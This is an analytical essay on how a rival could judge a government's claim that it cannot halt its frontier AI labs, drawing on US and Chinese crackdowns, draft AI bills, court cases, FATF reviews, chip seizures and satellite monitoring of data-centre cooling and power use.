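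However, cryptography is a small part of what the labs do, and their executives seem to have agreed with the government about it. Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research is done and who sees it, and he called encryption "a little bit of special case". If the government asked the same executives to stop all training, they would have to give up the source of their future income, so their cooperation in November is weak evidence that they would comply.

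Geo News reports that the NSA is considering firmer rules, under which AI researchers might need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and the agency might see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Washington tried something similar in the 1990s, when it sought to control the use and export of advanced encryption programs, and eventually had to give up. That failure is as much a part of the American record as the June shutdown, but a rival may not learn much from it about frontier training. Anyone could copy an encryption program onto a disk and take it abroad, whereas frontier training depends on data centres, which can't be moved that way.

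Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, expects the NSA's effort to fail because foreign companies would do the forbidden research themselves. He is questioning whether the restriction would be useful, not whether the government could impose it. A government pleading inability may conflate the two, saying it cannot stop its labs when it means that stopping them would achieve nothing while its rival's labs continue. The rival can answer that second claim by offering to stop its own labs.

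Some of the American government's control over AI is deliberately hidden. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a framework under which the administration had, in effect, begun to license AI models. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. VandeHei reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several". He names none of them, so a careful analyst would want a second source. He also describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most advanced models for dangerous behaviour. If so, at least one American agency understands what the labs are building, which would make it harder for the government to claim that it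 lacks the practical ability to halt them.

In public, the same administration has presented self-regulation as its policy. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. The White House had already shut down two models in June, so the accord is better read as a choice, though a rival could mistake it for the most that a government without real powers could obtain.

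The accord has since given the government some leverage over the companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that when OpenAI and Anthropic issued their statement on cryptography, the administration coordinated its own statement with them, and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, reminded the companies of their commitments under the accord. Such close agreement between officials and executives would count against a later claim that the government cannot halt its labs.

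None of this proves that an American president could halt frontier training. Because the framework is secret, a rival cannot tell whether it contains strong powers or only requests that companies can ignore. An administration that really lacked the power to stop training could support its claim by letting the rival read the document.

### China's crackdown on its technology companies

Beijing's record goes back further and is much harsher. In the autumn of 2020 Ant Group, the payments and lending company founded by Jack Ma, was about to raise some $37 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The share sale would have been the largest in history and valued the company at more than $300 billion. On October 24 Ma gave a speech criticising China's financial regulators. On November 2 the regulators summoned him and published draft rules that would make Ant's lending business less profitable. The next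 day, two days before trading was to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. Shares in Ma's other company, Alibaba, which owned about a third of Ant, fell by about 8 per cent in New York. In 2023 Ant offered to buy back some of its shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion.

Regulators then acted against other companies. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. In July the cyberspace regulator opened an investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York, and then ordered app stores to remove its app.

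The tutoring ban is the most useful of these cases for judging what Beijing could do to its labs. In July 2021 the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued rules for private companies that taught school subjects to children. These companies could no longer make a profit from that teaching, raise money on the stock market or accept foreign investment. When the rules leaked, shares in TAL Education fell by 71 per cent in one day in New York, and shares in New Oriental by 54 per cent. New Oriental's founder later said the company had dismissed 60,000 people and its revenue had fallen by 80 per cent.

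Estimates of the market value that Chinese technology companies lost during the crackdown commonly exceed $1 trillion. Not all of that can be attributed to regulation, because investors were also worried about Covid lockdowns, a collapsing property market and the risk that American exchanges would expel Chinese companies. But the early losses did not deter officials, who could see share prices falling after the Ant decision and then treated the tutoring companies much more harshly.

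The tutoring ban shows several things that the American case does not. Beijing ended a whole industry's main business at once instead of restricting who could buy from it. The companies had no realistic way to challenge the rules in court. The government acted through a notice from the Party and the cabinet, without waiting for the legislature to pass a statute. If Beijing said that no law allowed it to halt frontier training, a rival would have little reason to believe it. A claim that a halt was politically impossible would be almost as weak, because the leadership had already ruined large, popular companies and stayed in power.

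A claim by Beijing that it could not enforce a halt in practice would be more credible, at least in part. After the 2021 crackdown on tutoring, some tutoring continued in private homes and under other names, and parents paid more for it. Small AI developers might hide in similar ways, but the leading labs could hardly do so.

Steel is a closer parallel, because mills are as hard to hide as data centres. For years the central government ordered cuts in steelmaking capacity, while local governments that depended on the mills for jobs and taxes let them keep running. Local officials who had invested in a data centre might protect a lab in the same way, by reporting that training had stopped when it had not. Leaders in Beijing who wanted a halt could then sincerely believe they had one. But a 2017 campaign closed about 140 million tonnes of illegal steel capacity, which suggests that local resistance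 is more likely to delay a determined central government than to stop it.

Beijing's crackdowns on Ant and the tutoring companies are weaker evidence of what it would want to do to its AI labs than of what it could do. The leadership saw Ant as a risk to the financial system, and it blamed tutoring for exhausting children and making them too expensive to raise, so weakening those companies served its aims. But it wants more AI. Since 2017, its official policy has been that China should lead the world in the field by 2030. Halting the labs would mean giving up that goal, and perhaps a military advantage, as well as the money.

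A government that treats AI as a national priority would give up more by halting it, but would keep most of its tools for doing so. Beijing would still have its regulators, the Party committees inside companies and the power to issue binding notices. A leader in Beijing who put a halt above everything else would very probably succeed, and by that test a Chinese government that refused because AI mattered too much would be unwilling rather than unable. The priority could reduce its ability in one way, if the army or the security services ran their own training and could shield it from civilian regulators. That would be an unusual admission for Beijing to make, and it would shift the question away from private labs altogether.

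### Questions to ask of any record

An analyst can use the following questions to assess another country's record, or to reassess these two countries after a new episode.

- What exactly did the government stop? Blocking a share listing or a product launch is some way from stopping training. An order that ended research already under way inside a company is better evidence.
- Did the company want to continue? Governments get little credit for stopping people who were happy to stop. The most informative cases are those in which a company sued, moved staff abroad or ignored the order, and the government prevailed anyway.
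- Was the company at home, and did the government value it? In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority objected to ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew it from the country for about four weeks. Italy was one small market for an American company, so the episode is poor evidence that Rome could stop an Italian lab that it was proud of.
- How long did the restriction hold? Shutting a model down for a few weeks takes an order and a nervous company. Keeping a halt in place for years takes inspectors, money and successive leaders who agree with it.
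- Where did the government fail, and would the same cause apply to frontier training? Failures to control things that people can copy or do at home are weak support for a plea about large data centres. Failures against a few big companies with known addresses would be strong support.
- What has it never tried? An empty record is compatible with weakness, but also with a government that never wanted to act, so it should leave the analyst's opinion roughly where it was.
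- Does it still have the power? A court may since have narrowed the statute, the officials who understood the industry may have left, or the labs may have moved their compute abroad. A government that stopped companies easily in the past can still be telling the truth when it says that it cannot stop its labs, but it should be able to say what has changed.

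## Judging new laws, prosecutions and court defeats

A government that says it cannot halt its AI labs can usually point to some legal effort, such as a bill before the legislature, a charge against a lab, or a court defeat. Unlike the crackdowns of earlier years, these acts come after the demand for a halt, and the officials behind them know that a rival is watching. Each could be sincere, but a government that is only pretending could easily fake any of them. The difference usually lies in details such as when a law takes effect or whether the government appealed a ruling.

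### Reading a new law

By December 4, 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four co-sponsors from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and Trahan has since revised it. The SAFE AI Act followed in November as an outline, presented as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim,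 Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). A rival would have five things to check if Washington offered one of these bills as proof that it was trying to stop its labs.

**Does the law cover training?** MONITOR would require labs to get approval before releasing a model, so a lab could keep training models, and perhaps use them internally, without ever applying. SAFE would go further by letting its regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs" to development, which would presumably include compute. A limit of zero growth would be a halt, although a court might doubt that Congress had meant to allow one.

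The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers training. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Each order must name a developer and its models, though it would also cover later models trained largely on the outputs of a named one. A general halt would still need a separate order, and a separate finding of danger, for every lab.

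Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe rules designed to limit training in *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest would make labs spend all their compute on inference for outside customers, leaving none for building new models. A looser version would reserve 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research that the labs must publish. They believe the US government could already impose such rules with little setup. If so, the lack of a new statute is a poor excuse for not acting, though Bullock and colleagues were much less confident about what existing law allows.

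**When does it take effect?** Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. A government pretending it can't halt its labs would willingly pass a law that takes effect only after they have finished the models it wants. A sincere government also needs time to write rules and hire people, so a delay is suspicious mainly when the law does nothing in the meantime.

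The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors therefore risk very little by introducing a bill in December, and a rival learns more from whether they reintroduce it in January and win a vote. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. That month Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A Republican president who blamed Congress for the lack of a law would have to explain what he had done to change those senators' minds.

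**Does the regulator have money and staff?** A requirement to test models binds only as far as the testing agency can keep up with new releases, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, authorised $100 million a year for the regulator from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from the labs and higher pay for technical experts, according to *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The FRONTIER Act, the shorter July bill that grew out of that draft, contained no money. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a Canary Institute commentary, called the proposed head of the regulator "an at-will appointee with no budget" and noted that the office could not subpoena documents. Congress often votes the money separately, so the analyst should look at the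 next spending bill before concluding that the omission was deliberate.

**Would the penalties deter a lab?** Under the July text, defying an emergency order would bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting separately, so one continuing violation could cost up to $3.65 billion a year. The bill's top tier of developers starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, so the maximum fine would roughly double the annual AI costs of a lab that only just qualified. A richer lab might pay the fine if it expected its next model to win the market. But anyone who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years, which executives would find harder to treat as a business expense.

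**Who can waive the law?** Officials can waive a law in effect without issuing a formal waiver. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that nothing in the July bill obliges the Secretary to act on a report of danger. A first order lapses after 45 days at most and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding, so a Secretary who wanted training to resume could let the order lapse. The regulator may also raise the computing threshold that brings a model under the law, but may not lower it. There are good reasons for such clauses, including fairness to the companies, but the clauses leave the decision with a political appointee, so the rival still has to judge what that appointee wants.

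A law can reduce what a government is able to do. The July bill would have made its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Orders on other grounds might still be valid, but an administration that let its 90 days lapse could truthfully say that it had no other power to stop that danger. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, similarly argued that a leaked draft Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. A government that backed such a law and later said it could not act would have created that limit itself, as Schelling's house buyer did.

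China's draft export controls fail the first check. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but lets foreigners use them through websites and apps. It does not stop Chinese labs from training anything, and it could help them stay ahead of foreign competitors by keeping techniques at home, so it is no evidence that Beijing wants a halt. It is some evidence that Beijing could impose one, because officials who can list 23 technologies must know a fair amount about what the labs are doing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect, so officials will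 soon know more.

### Laws on paper and laws in use

Even a law that passes all five checks may go unused. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has worked on this problem for years and gives each country two sets of marks. The marks for "technical compliance" show whether the country has the laws, agencies and powers that the FATF's 40 recommendations call for. The marks for "effectiveness" show whether these work, based on 11 outcomes, such as whether terrorist financiers go to prison. To judge effectiveness, assessors visit the country, question investigators and ask for case files and statistics.

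The two scores can differ widely. An analyst of AI labs could score a halt law the same way, first reading the statute and then checking how many surprise inspections the regulator has made, how many training runs it has stopped and whether anyone has paid a fine.

The FATF, a sceptical outside body, demanded results from Pakistan as well as laws. In June 2018 it put Pakistan on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, which makes foreign banks warier of doing business there. To get off the list, Pakistan had to complete a 27-point plan. Some points concerned laws, but others required it to show that it was prosecuting the leaders of groups under United Nations sanctions, seizing their assets and securing sentences harsh enough to deter. In 2021 the FATF added a seven-point plan on money laundering. A regional partner body assessed Pakistan in 2019 and found it compliant or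 largely compliant with only 10 of the 40 recommendations, and rated it "low" on 10 of the 11 outcomes.

Pakistan then took many steps within a few years. In March 2019 the government said that it had taken over 182 religious schools and detained more than 100 people. Parliament passed over a dozen laws in 2020. Courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism in February 2020 and gave him further, much longer sentences in 2022. They also jailed Zakiur Rehman Lakhvi in 2021 and Sajid Mir in 2022. India and the United States accuse both men of helping to plan the 2008 attack on Mumbai, and Pakistani officials had reportedly described Mir as dead before he was jailed. By August 2022 Pakistan was compliant or largely compliant with 38 of the FATF's recommendations. The FATF sent a team to check that the reforms were real and took Pakistan off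 the list that October.

India in particular doubted that they were. Pakistan had detained Saeed several times since 2001 and released him each time. His first conviction came days before a FATF meeting, and it was for financing terrorism, not for the Mumbai attack. Pakistan had also held Masood Azhar, who leads another militant group, Jaish-e-Mohammed, for about a year from December 2001, but never convicted him. It later said that he was in Afghanistan, which the Taliban denied. Pakistan answered that its long sentences were not for show, and that politics had kept it on the list. In 2021 it cited reports that India's foreign minister had credited his own government with keeping Pakistan there.

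The convictions cast doubt on Pakistan's earlier excuses. In November 2017, a judicial board freed Saeed from house arrest, citing a lack of evidence. Little more than two years later, a court convicted him under a 1997 anti-terrorism act. New laws and better-trained investigators may explain part of the change, but the main difference seems to be that inaction now had serious consequences for Pakistan. If a government under pressure suddenly does what it had called impossible, it was probably at least partly unwilling before.

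Reforms made under pressure can still be useful. The FATF needed Pakistan to jail terrorist financiers, whether or not it did so willingly. A rival that wants frontier training to stop could likewise accept a reluctant halt, provided that it keeps checking, because a government that acts only under pressure may relax once the pressure ends.

### The REvil arrests, date by date

The value of an arrest can change as the case goes on. REvil, a Russian-speaking criminal group, encrypted companies' files and demanded payment to unlock them. In 2021 its software hit the meat producer JBS and, through the software firm Kaseya, hundreds of smaller businesses. President Biden pressed Vladimir Putin to act against such groups operating from Russia.

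On January 14, 2022, Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected hackers, at the request of the United States. It reported seizing more than 426 million roubles, $600,000, €500,000 and 20 expensive cars. An observer that day should have concluded that Moscow could find and arrest such hackers when it chose to, which badly weakened any claim that they were beyond its reach. The raids were much weaker evidence that it would keep doing so. Russia had more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine at the time and may have wanted something to trade. Arrests also suit an undecided government, because it can release the suspects later.

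By May 2022, Russia had invaded Ukraine, the Russian and American governments had stopped talking about cybercrime, and the newspaper *Kommersant* had reported that the case had shrunk to charges over stolen payment cards. The observer should then have thought it less likely that Moscow wanted to punish attacks on American companies. But prosecutors also needed evidence from the United States, which had stopped supplying it, so the case may have shrunk partly because they could not prove more.

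In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years. This should have moved the observer slightly back towards thinking the prosecution was genuine, because a case staged purely for an American audience would have had no reason to continue once that audience had gone. Then in June 2025 another court sentenced four more defendants to five years each and released them immediately. Russian law generally counts a day in pre-trial detention as a day and a half in an ordinary prison colony, so their three years and five months in custody already covered the sentence.

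Eight men spent years in custody, a harsher outcome than a sham prosecution usually brings, but none was convicted of the attacks on JBS or Kaseya. The raids showed in a day that the government could act against the group, but three years later it was still unclear whether it was willing to.

### Prosecutions of labs

If a government arrested the head of a frontier lab, the analyst should first find out whether the lab was still training models. A trial can last for years, and a government that is only pretending it can't halt its labs could let one run while the lab's data centres carried on as before. If the prosecutor asks the court to suspend training until the verdict, that is stronger evidence of sincerity, because it risks the work a pretending government wants to protect. The charge matters as well, since a conviction for tax fraud might remove an executive without affecting training.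 So does the choice of defendant, because a pretending government loses little by prosecuting a small developer that the leading labs would be glad to see gone.

No federal case against an American lab seems to meet this standard. The closest is a state case in which, Lau and colleagues report, Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. A state's lawsuit is not evidence of what the federal government wants, but a rival could learn something from whether federal lawyers supported Florida, opposed it or stayed out. In the copyright dispute between OpenAI and *The New York Times*, the Justice Department took OpenAI's side. That case has little to do with safety, but an administration that was really fighting its labs would probably have been less willing to help one.

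### Losing in court

Losing before an independent court is some of the best evidence a government can offer that it legally cannot act, because the government does not control the judges. The clearest American example is the steel seizure case of 1952, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Truman feared that a strike would cut off steel for weapons, so on April 8 he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and a district judge ruled against Truman on April 29. The Supreme Court also ruled against him on June 2, by six votes to three. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

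The court was unlikely to favor the companies or be hostile to the president, since Truman or his Democratic predecessor, Franklin Roosevelt, had appointed all nine justices. The government also behaved as though it wanted to win. It obtained a stay from the appeals court a day after its first defeat and had the case before the Supreme Court within two weeks. Truman had told Congress at the outset that it could choose another course, and after losing he asked it for the power to seize the mills, but Congress refused. A foreign observer in the summer of 1952 could reasonably have concluded that the president was unable to keep control of the mills.

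In the case's first hearing, the government's lawyer claimed an emergency power that only elections and impeachment could limit, a position so extreme that it embarrassed the White House. Overconfidence explains this better than deliberate failure does, because the government later appealed and made requests to Congress. An observer at the hearing might still have suspected a sham, so the case is a reason not to infer one from a single poor argument.

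Truman also had a legal alternative to seizing the mills. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let a president ask a court to delay a dangerous strike for 80 days. He disliked the act, which had become law over his veto, and would not use it in 1952 even when Congress urged him to. An administration that lost a case over one kind of halt order might likewise have other powers that it preferred not to use.

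In an influential concurring opinion in the case Truman lost, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress has ruled it out. If Congress passed the exclusive procedure in the July version of the *FRONTIER Act*, a president who bypassed it would therefore be in the weakest position. A president who followed it would be well protected, because the act would stop courts from reviewing a first order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order replaced it.

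When a government reports a court defeat, the analyst should therefore read what it filed and check whether it relied on its strongest statute, whether independent lawyers thought it could win before the ruling, and whether it sent the lawyers it uses for cases it cares about. The US federal government usually has 60 days to appeal a civil judgment, so a missed deadline is easy to spot. Governments sometimes skip an appeal to avoid a worse precedent from a higher court, but a sincere one would then send the legislature a draft bill and work seriously to win votes. If the government neither appealed nor sought legislation, its defeat is weak evidence that it cannot halt its labs. So is a loss in a country whose courts never defy the leadership. An American administration that accepted its first defeat would also look much less determined than it had been in June 2026.

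The table sets out what each legal act would cost a government that was only pretending, and what would give the pretence away.

| Legal act | Cost to a feigner | Sign of a sham |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing a bill | Almost none | The government never asks its own party to vote for it |
| Passing a law that can stop training | High if it binds at once, low if officials can decline to use it | A distant start date, or orders that lapse unless someone renews them |
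| Setting up a regulator | Some money, and the risk of embarrassing findings | No budget, vacant posts, or no power to demand documents |
| Restricting exports or release | Little, and the labs may even benefit | Training continues as before |
| Prosecuting a leading lab | The risk of winning | Charges unrelated to training, and no request to suspend it during the case |
| Arresting individuals | Little if it can release them later | Minor suspects, shrinking charges and quiet releases |
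| Defending a halt order in court | The risk that the judges uphold it | The strongest statute goes unused, or the government accepts its first defeat |
| Asking the legislature for power after a defeat | The risk of getting it | A speech with no draft text and no effort to find votes |

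## Judging seizures of compute and changes in data-centre power use

Seizing a lab's chips forces it to stop training, whereas a lab that loses in court can continue while it appeals. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks large data centres from public evidence. According to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), a one-gigawatt data centre draws about as much electricity as a million American homes. Its *Methodology* puts the cost of servers and networking at about $26 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment, with another $12 billion for buildings, land and power connections. A government that seizes such a site may owe its owner compensation on that scale, and it will frighten investors who were planning to build the next one.

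A successful seizure disproves a government's claim that it cannot reach its labs. A government that makes this claim is therefore unlikely to seize a leading lab's main sites, but it may seize something smaller. If it is pretending, it could take a minor developer's chips, or old chips that their owner was about to replace, and present the raid as proof that it is doing all it can. A sincere government might seize everything it can reach and still fail to halt a lab, because a court returns the chips or the lab rents others abroad. The analyst should compare what the government took with the computing power the lab could still use.

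### Stopping the work or taking it over

A government that seizes every chip a leading lab owns may still want to continue the lab's work itself. If a defence ministry takes over a data centre, keeps the engineers and leaves the machines running, the training continues under a new owner. Something similar has happened in bitcoin mining, in which computers race to solve numerical puzzles and earn new coins. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, but Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* reports that the country's estimated mining capacity rose by about 20 per cent in the following quarterly count. The state does most of the country's mining, and the ban falls on private miners who draw on the residential grid, so an observer who read only the ban would have wrongly concluded that Venezuela was giving up mining.

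After a seizure, the analyst should find out who holds the chips and where the lab's researchers went. An army or intelligence service with its own AI programme has a use for the chips, while a court-appointed trustee does not. A state that puts the researchers on its own payroll probably intends to continue their work. Seizing the chips alone does not remove the lab's existing models, which are files that someone can copy before the raid.

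Seized chips cannot train anything once they are switched off, but continued power use is ambiguous. The chips may be training models for the state, or a sincere government might be keeping part of the site running for hospitals and businesses that depend on models there. Power use is better evidence when a government has said what it will do. If it announces that a seized site is switched off while the cooling plant is still giving off heat, a rival can tell that the announcement is false.

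The analyst should then ask how quickly the government could reverse the seizure. It can restart chips that are still in their racks within days, but chips in a warehouse take months to reinstall, and chips that it has destroyed or sent abroad must be replaced. The longer chips are stored, the less the government regains by reinstalling them, because they soon become outdated. The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, a store of chips that matched the largest site today would have only an eighth of the largest site's capacity after 21 months. For the same reason, a government gives up little by seizing chips that are already old.

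Libya and South Africa both gave up nuclear weapons programmes, in different ways. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship carrying parts to Libya for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. That December, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would abandon its programme. An American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents to Tennessee in January 2004, and a ship took away more than 1,000 tons of centrifuge and missile parts in March. To restart the programme, Libya would then have had to buy everything again from a smuggling network that was collapsing.

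Libya gave up less than one might infer from the tonnage, though, because much of the equipment was still in crates and the country had never had a working enrichment plant. Similarly, a government that exported chips its labs had not yet installed would reduce what the labs could train later but would not interrupt training already under way.

South Africa dismantled six finished nuclear bombs in 1990 and 1991, before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and President F. W. de Klerk revealed their existence only in March 1993. The government kept the highly enriched uranium in the country under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. It had also destroyed the weapon designs, which made rebuilding harder but left inspectors less to examine. They had to use the enrichment plant's old operating records to estimate how much uranium it should have produced, then compare that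 with what South Africa declared. They found no sign that any was missing.

Outsiders could see that Libya's equipment had gone. In South Africa they had to rely on records, seals and continued access, because the uranium was still there and another government might have wanted to use it. A state that seized its labs' chips and kept them at home would be in South Africa's position. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce agreements on AI, accordingly includes continuous checks that powered-off hardware stays off. Neither Libya nor South Africa had to take anything from a private company, so their cases are a poor guide to how hard it would be to seize a lab's chips. They are more useful for judging whether a government has put seized chips out of use.

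### What outsiders can see

A rival can check some of this without permission, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is large and mostly outdoors. Epoch AI tells AI data centres from warehouses and factories in satellite images by looking for a combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation. It finds candidate sites through news reports, company announcements and local permits, and sometimes by searching images of a county for newly cleared land.

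Its analysts then count the cooling units and measure their fans. From the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, they estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and from that the power of the computing equipment inside:

computing power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

Estimating how much power a data centre's chips use from its cooling capacity requires an allowance for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed almost exactly the same capacity. To estimate computing capacity from power use, analysts usually have to infer which chips are inside from the owner's purchases.

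Few estimates can be checked that closely against a permit. Going by the product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. Epoch AI reckons that 80 per cent of its estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, a range of about 214 to 420 megawatts for a site estimated at 300. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, their estimate came to 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of chips have no obvious fans.

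Permits provide some of the missing information. Backup generators burn diesel, so a data centre in the United States normally needs an air-quality permit that lists them, and local governments often put these permits online. Other countries publish less. An analyst in Beijing can therefore learn more about American sites than an analyst in Washington can learn about Chinese ones. Outsiders can still estimate the size of some Chinese sites. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world.

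Satellite and aerial images can also expose false or careless statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with images of it. In April 2025 the builder said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still going up in August. At xAI's first Colossus site, in Memphis, an aerial photograph showed 35 gas turbines when the company had been offered permits for 15. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October 2025 showed 12. A rival could use the same method to see whether a regulator's order has changed anything at a site.

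Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site with a tenth as many chips can use the sort of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, in which a classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government or lab trying to hide a site could make even 10,000 to 100,000 chips hard to find.

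Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had located only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but had traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The 15 per cent figure came from Epoch AI's early data, which covered only large sites. By December 3, 2026, Epoch's database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent.

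Outsiders can find the largest sites using purchased images, so a government could plausibly claim ignorance only of small ones. But Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would have the computing capacity of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. To match that, a lab would need about 140 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each and would have to make them work together.

Cooling equipment shows how much heat a site could remove, not how much it is removing, so a count of fans would be the same the day after a halt began. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images better for following a site's construction than its operation. Thermal images can help show whether a finished site is running. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a British company, released a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres per pixel. According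 to the company, it showed which chillers and transformers were working and which parts of the site were dormant. SatVu sells such images, so it has an interest in praising them, but a building that uses hundreds of megawatts cannot stay cool on the outside. A rival could use thermal images to check whether seized chips were off, but if the chips were on, the images would not show what they were being used for.

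### Why a site's total power use is weak evidence

Power use can help a rival check whether a government has done what it claims, such as shutting a site or making a lab halve its training, although total power is a poor measure even of this. High power use alone cannot show whether a government is unable to halt its labs or only pretending to be, because the labs keep training in both cases.

Outsiders usually have to guess how hard a data centre is working. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, studied 403 large American sites over the year to April 2025. The sites had an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts, so if all of them had run at full power all year they would have used about 141 terawatt-hours:

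403 sites × 39.9 megawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 141 terawatt-hours

No site runs at full capacity all year, so estimates of the sites' total electricity use depend on the average load assumed. The total is 68 terawatt-hours if the average load was 48 per cent of capacity, about 82 at the researchers' central assumption of 58 per cent, and 99 at 70 per cent. The gap of 31 terawatt-hours between the lowest and highest estimates equals about 3.5 gigawatts running day and night, so an observer who knew only the capacity of these sites could not tell whether the equivalent of three one-gigawatt data centres had been on or off all year.

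Measuring the load directly would remove that uncertainty, but it would not show what the electricity was for. A lab that stops training can use the same chips for inference, and if it has enough customers, the site will stay as busy as before. A lab could therefore obey the simplest of Lifland and colleagues' rules, which reserves all compute for outside customers, without using any less power. Philpot reports that some bitcoin miners in the United States are already converting their sites to AI while keeping the land and power supply.

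A site's power use can also fall while training continues. Storms and equipment failures cause outages, a company may shut down a hall to replace its chips, and a lab can move a training run to another site or country. Outsiders may not know whose work has stopped, because labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangements for each site are often secret.

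| What an observer sees | How a halt could cause it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Power use stays the same | The lab switches its chips from training to inference | Training continues |
| Power use falls at one site | The lab stops training there | An outage, a change of chips, or a move to another site |
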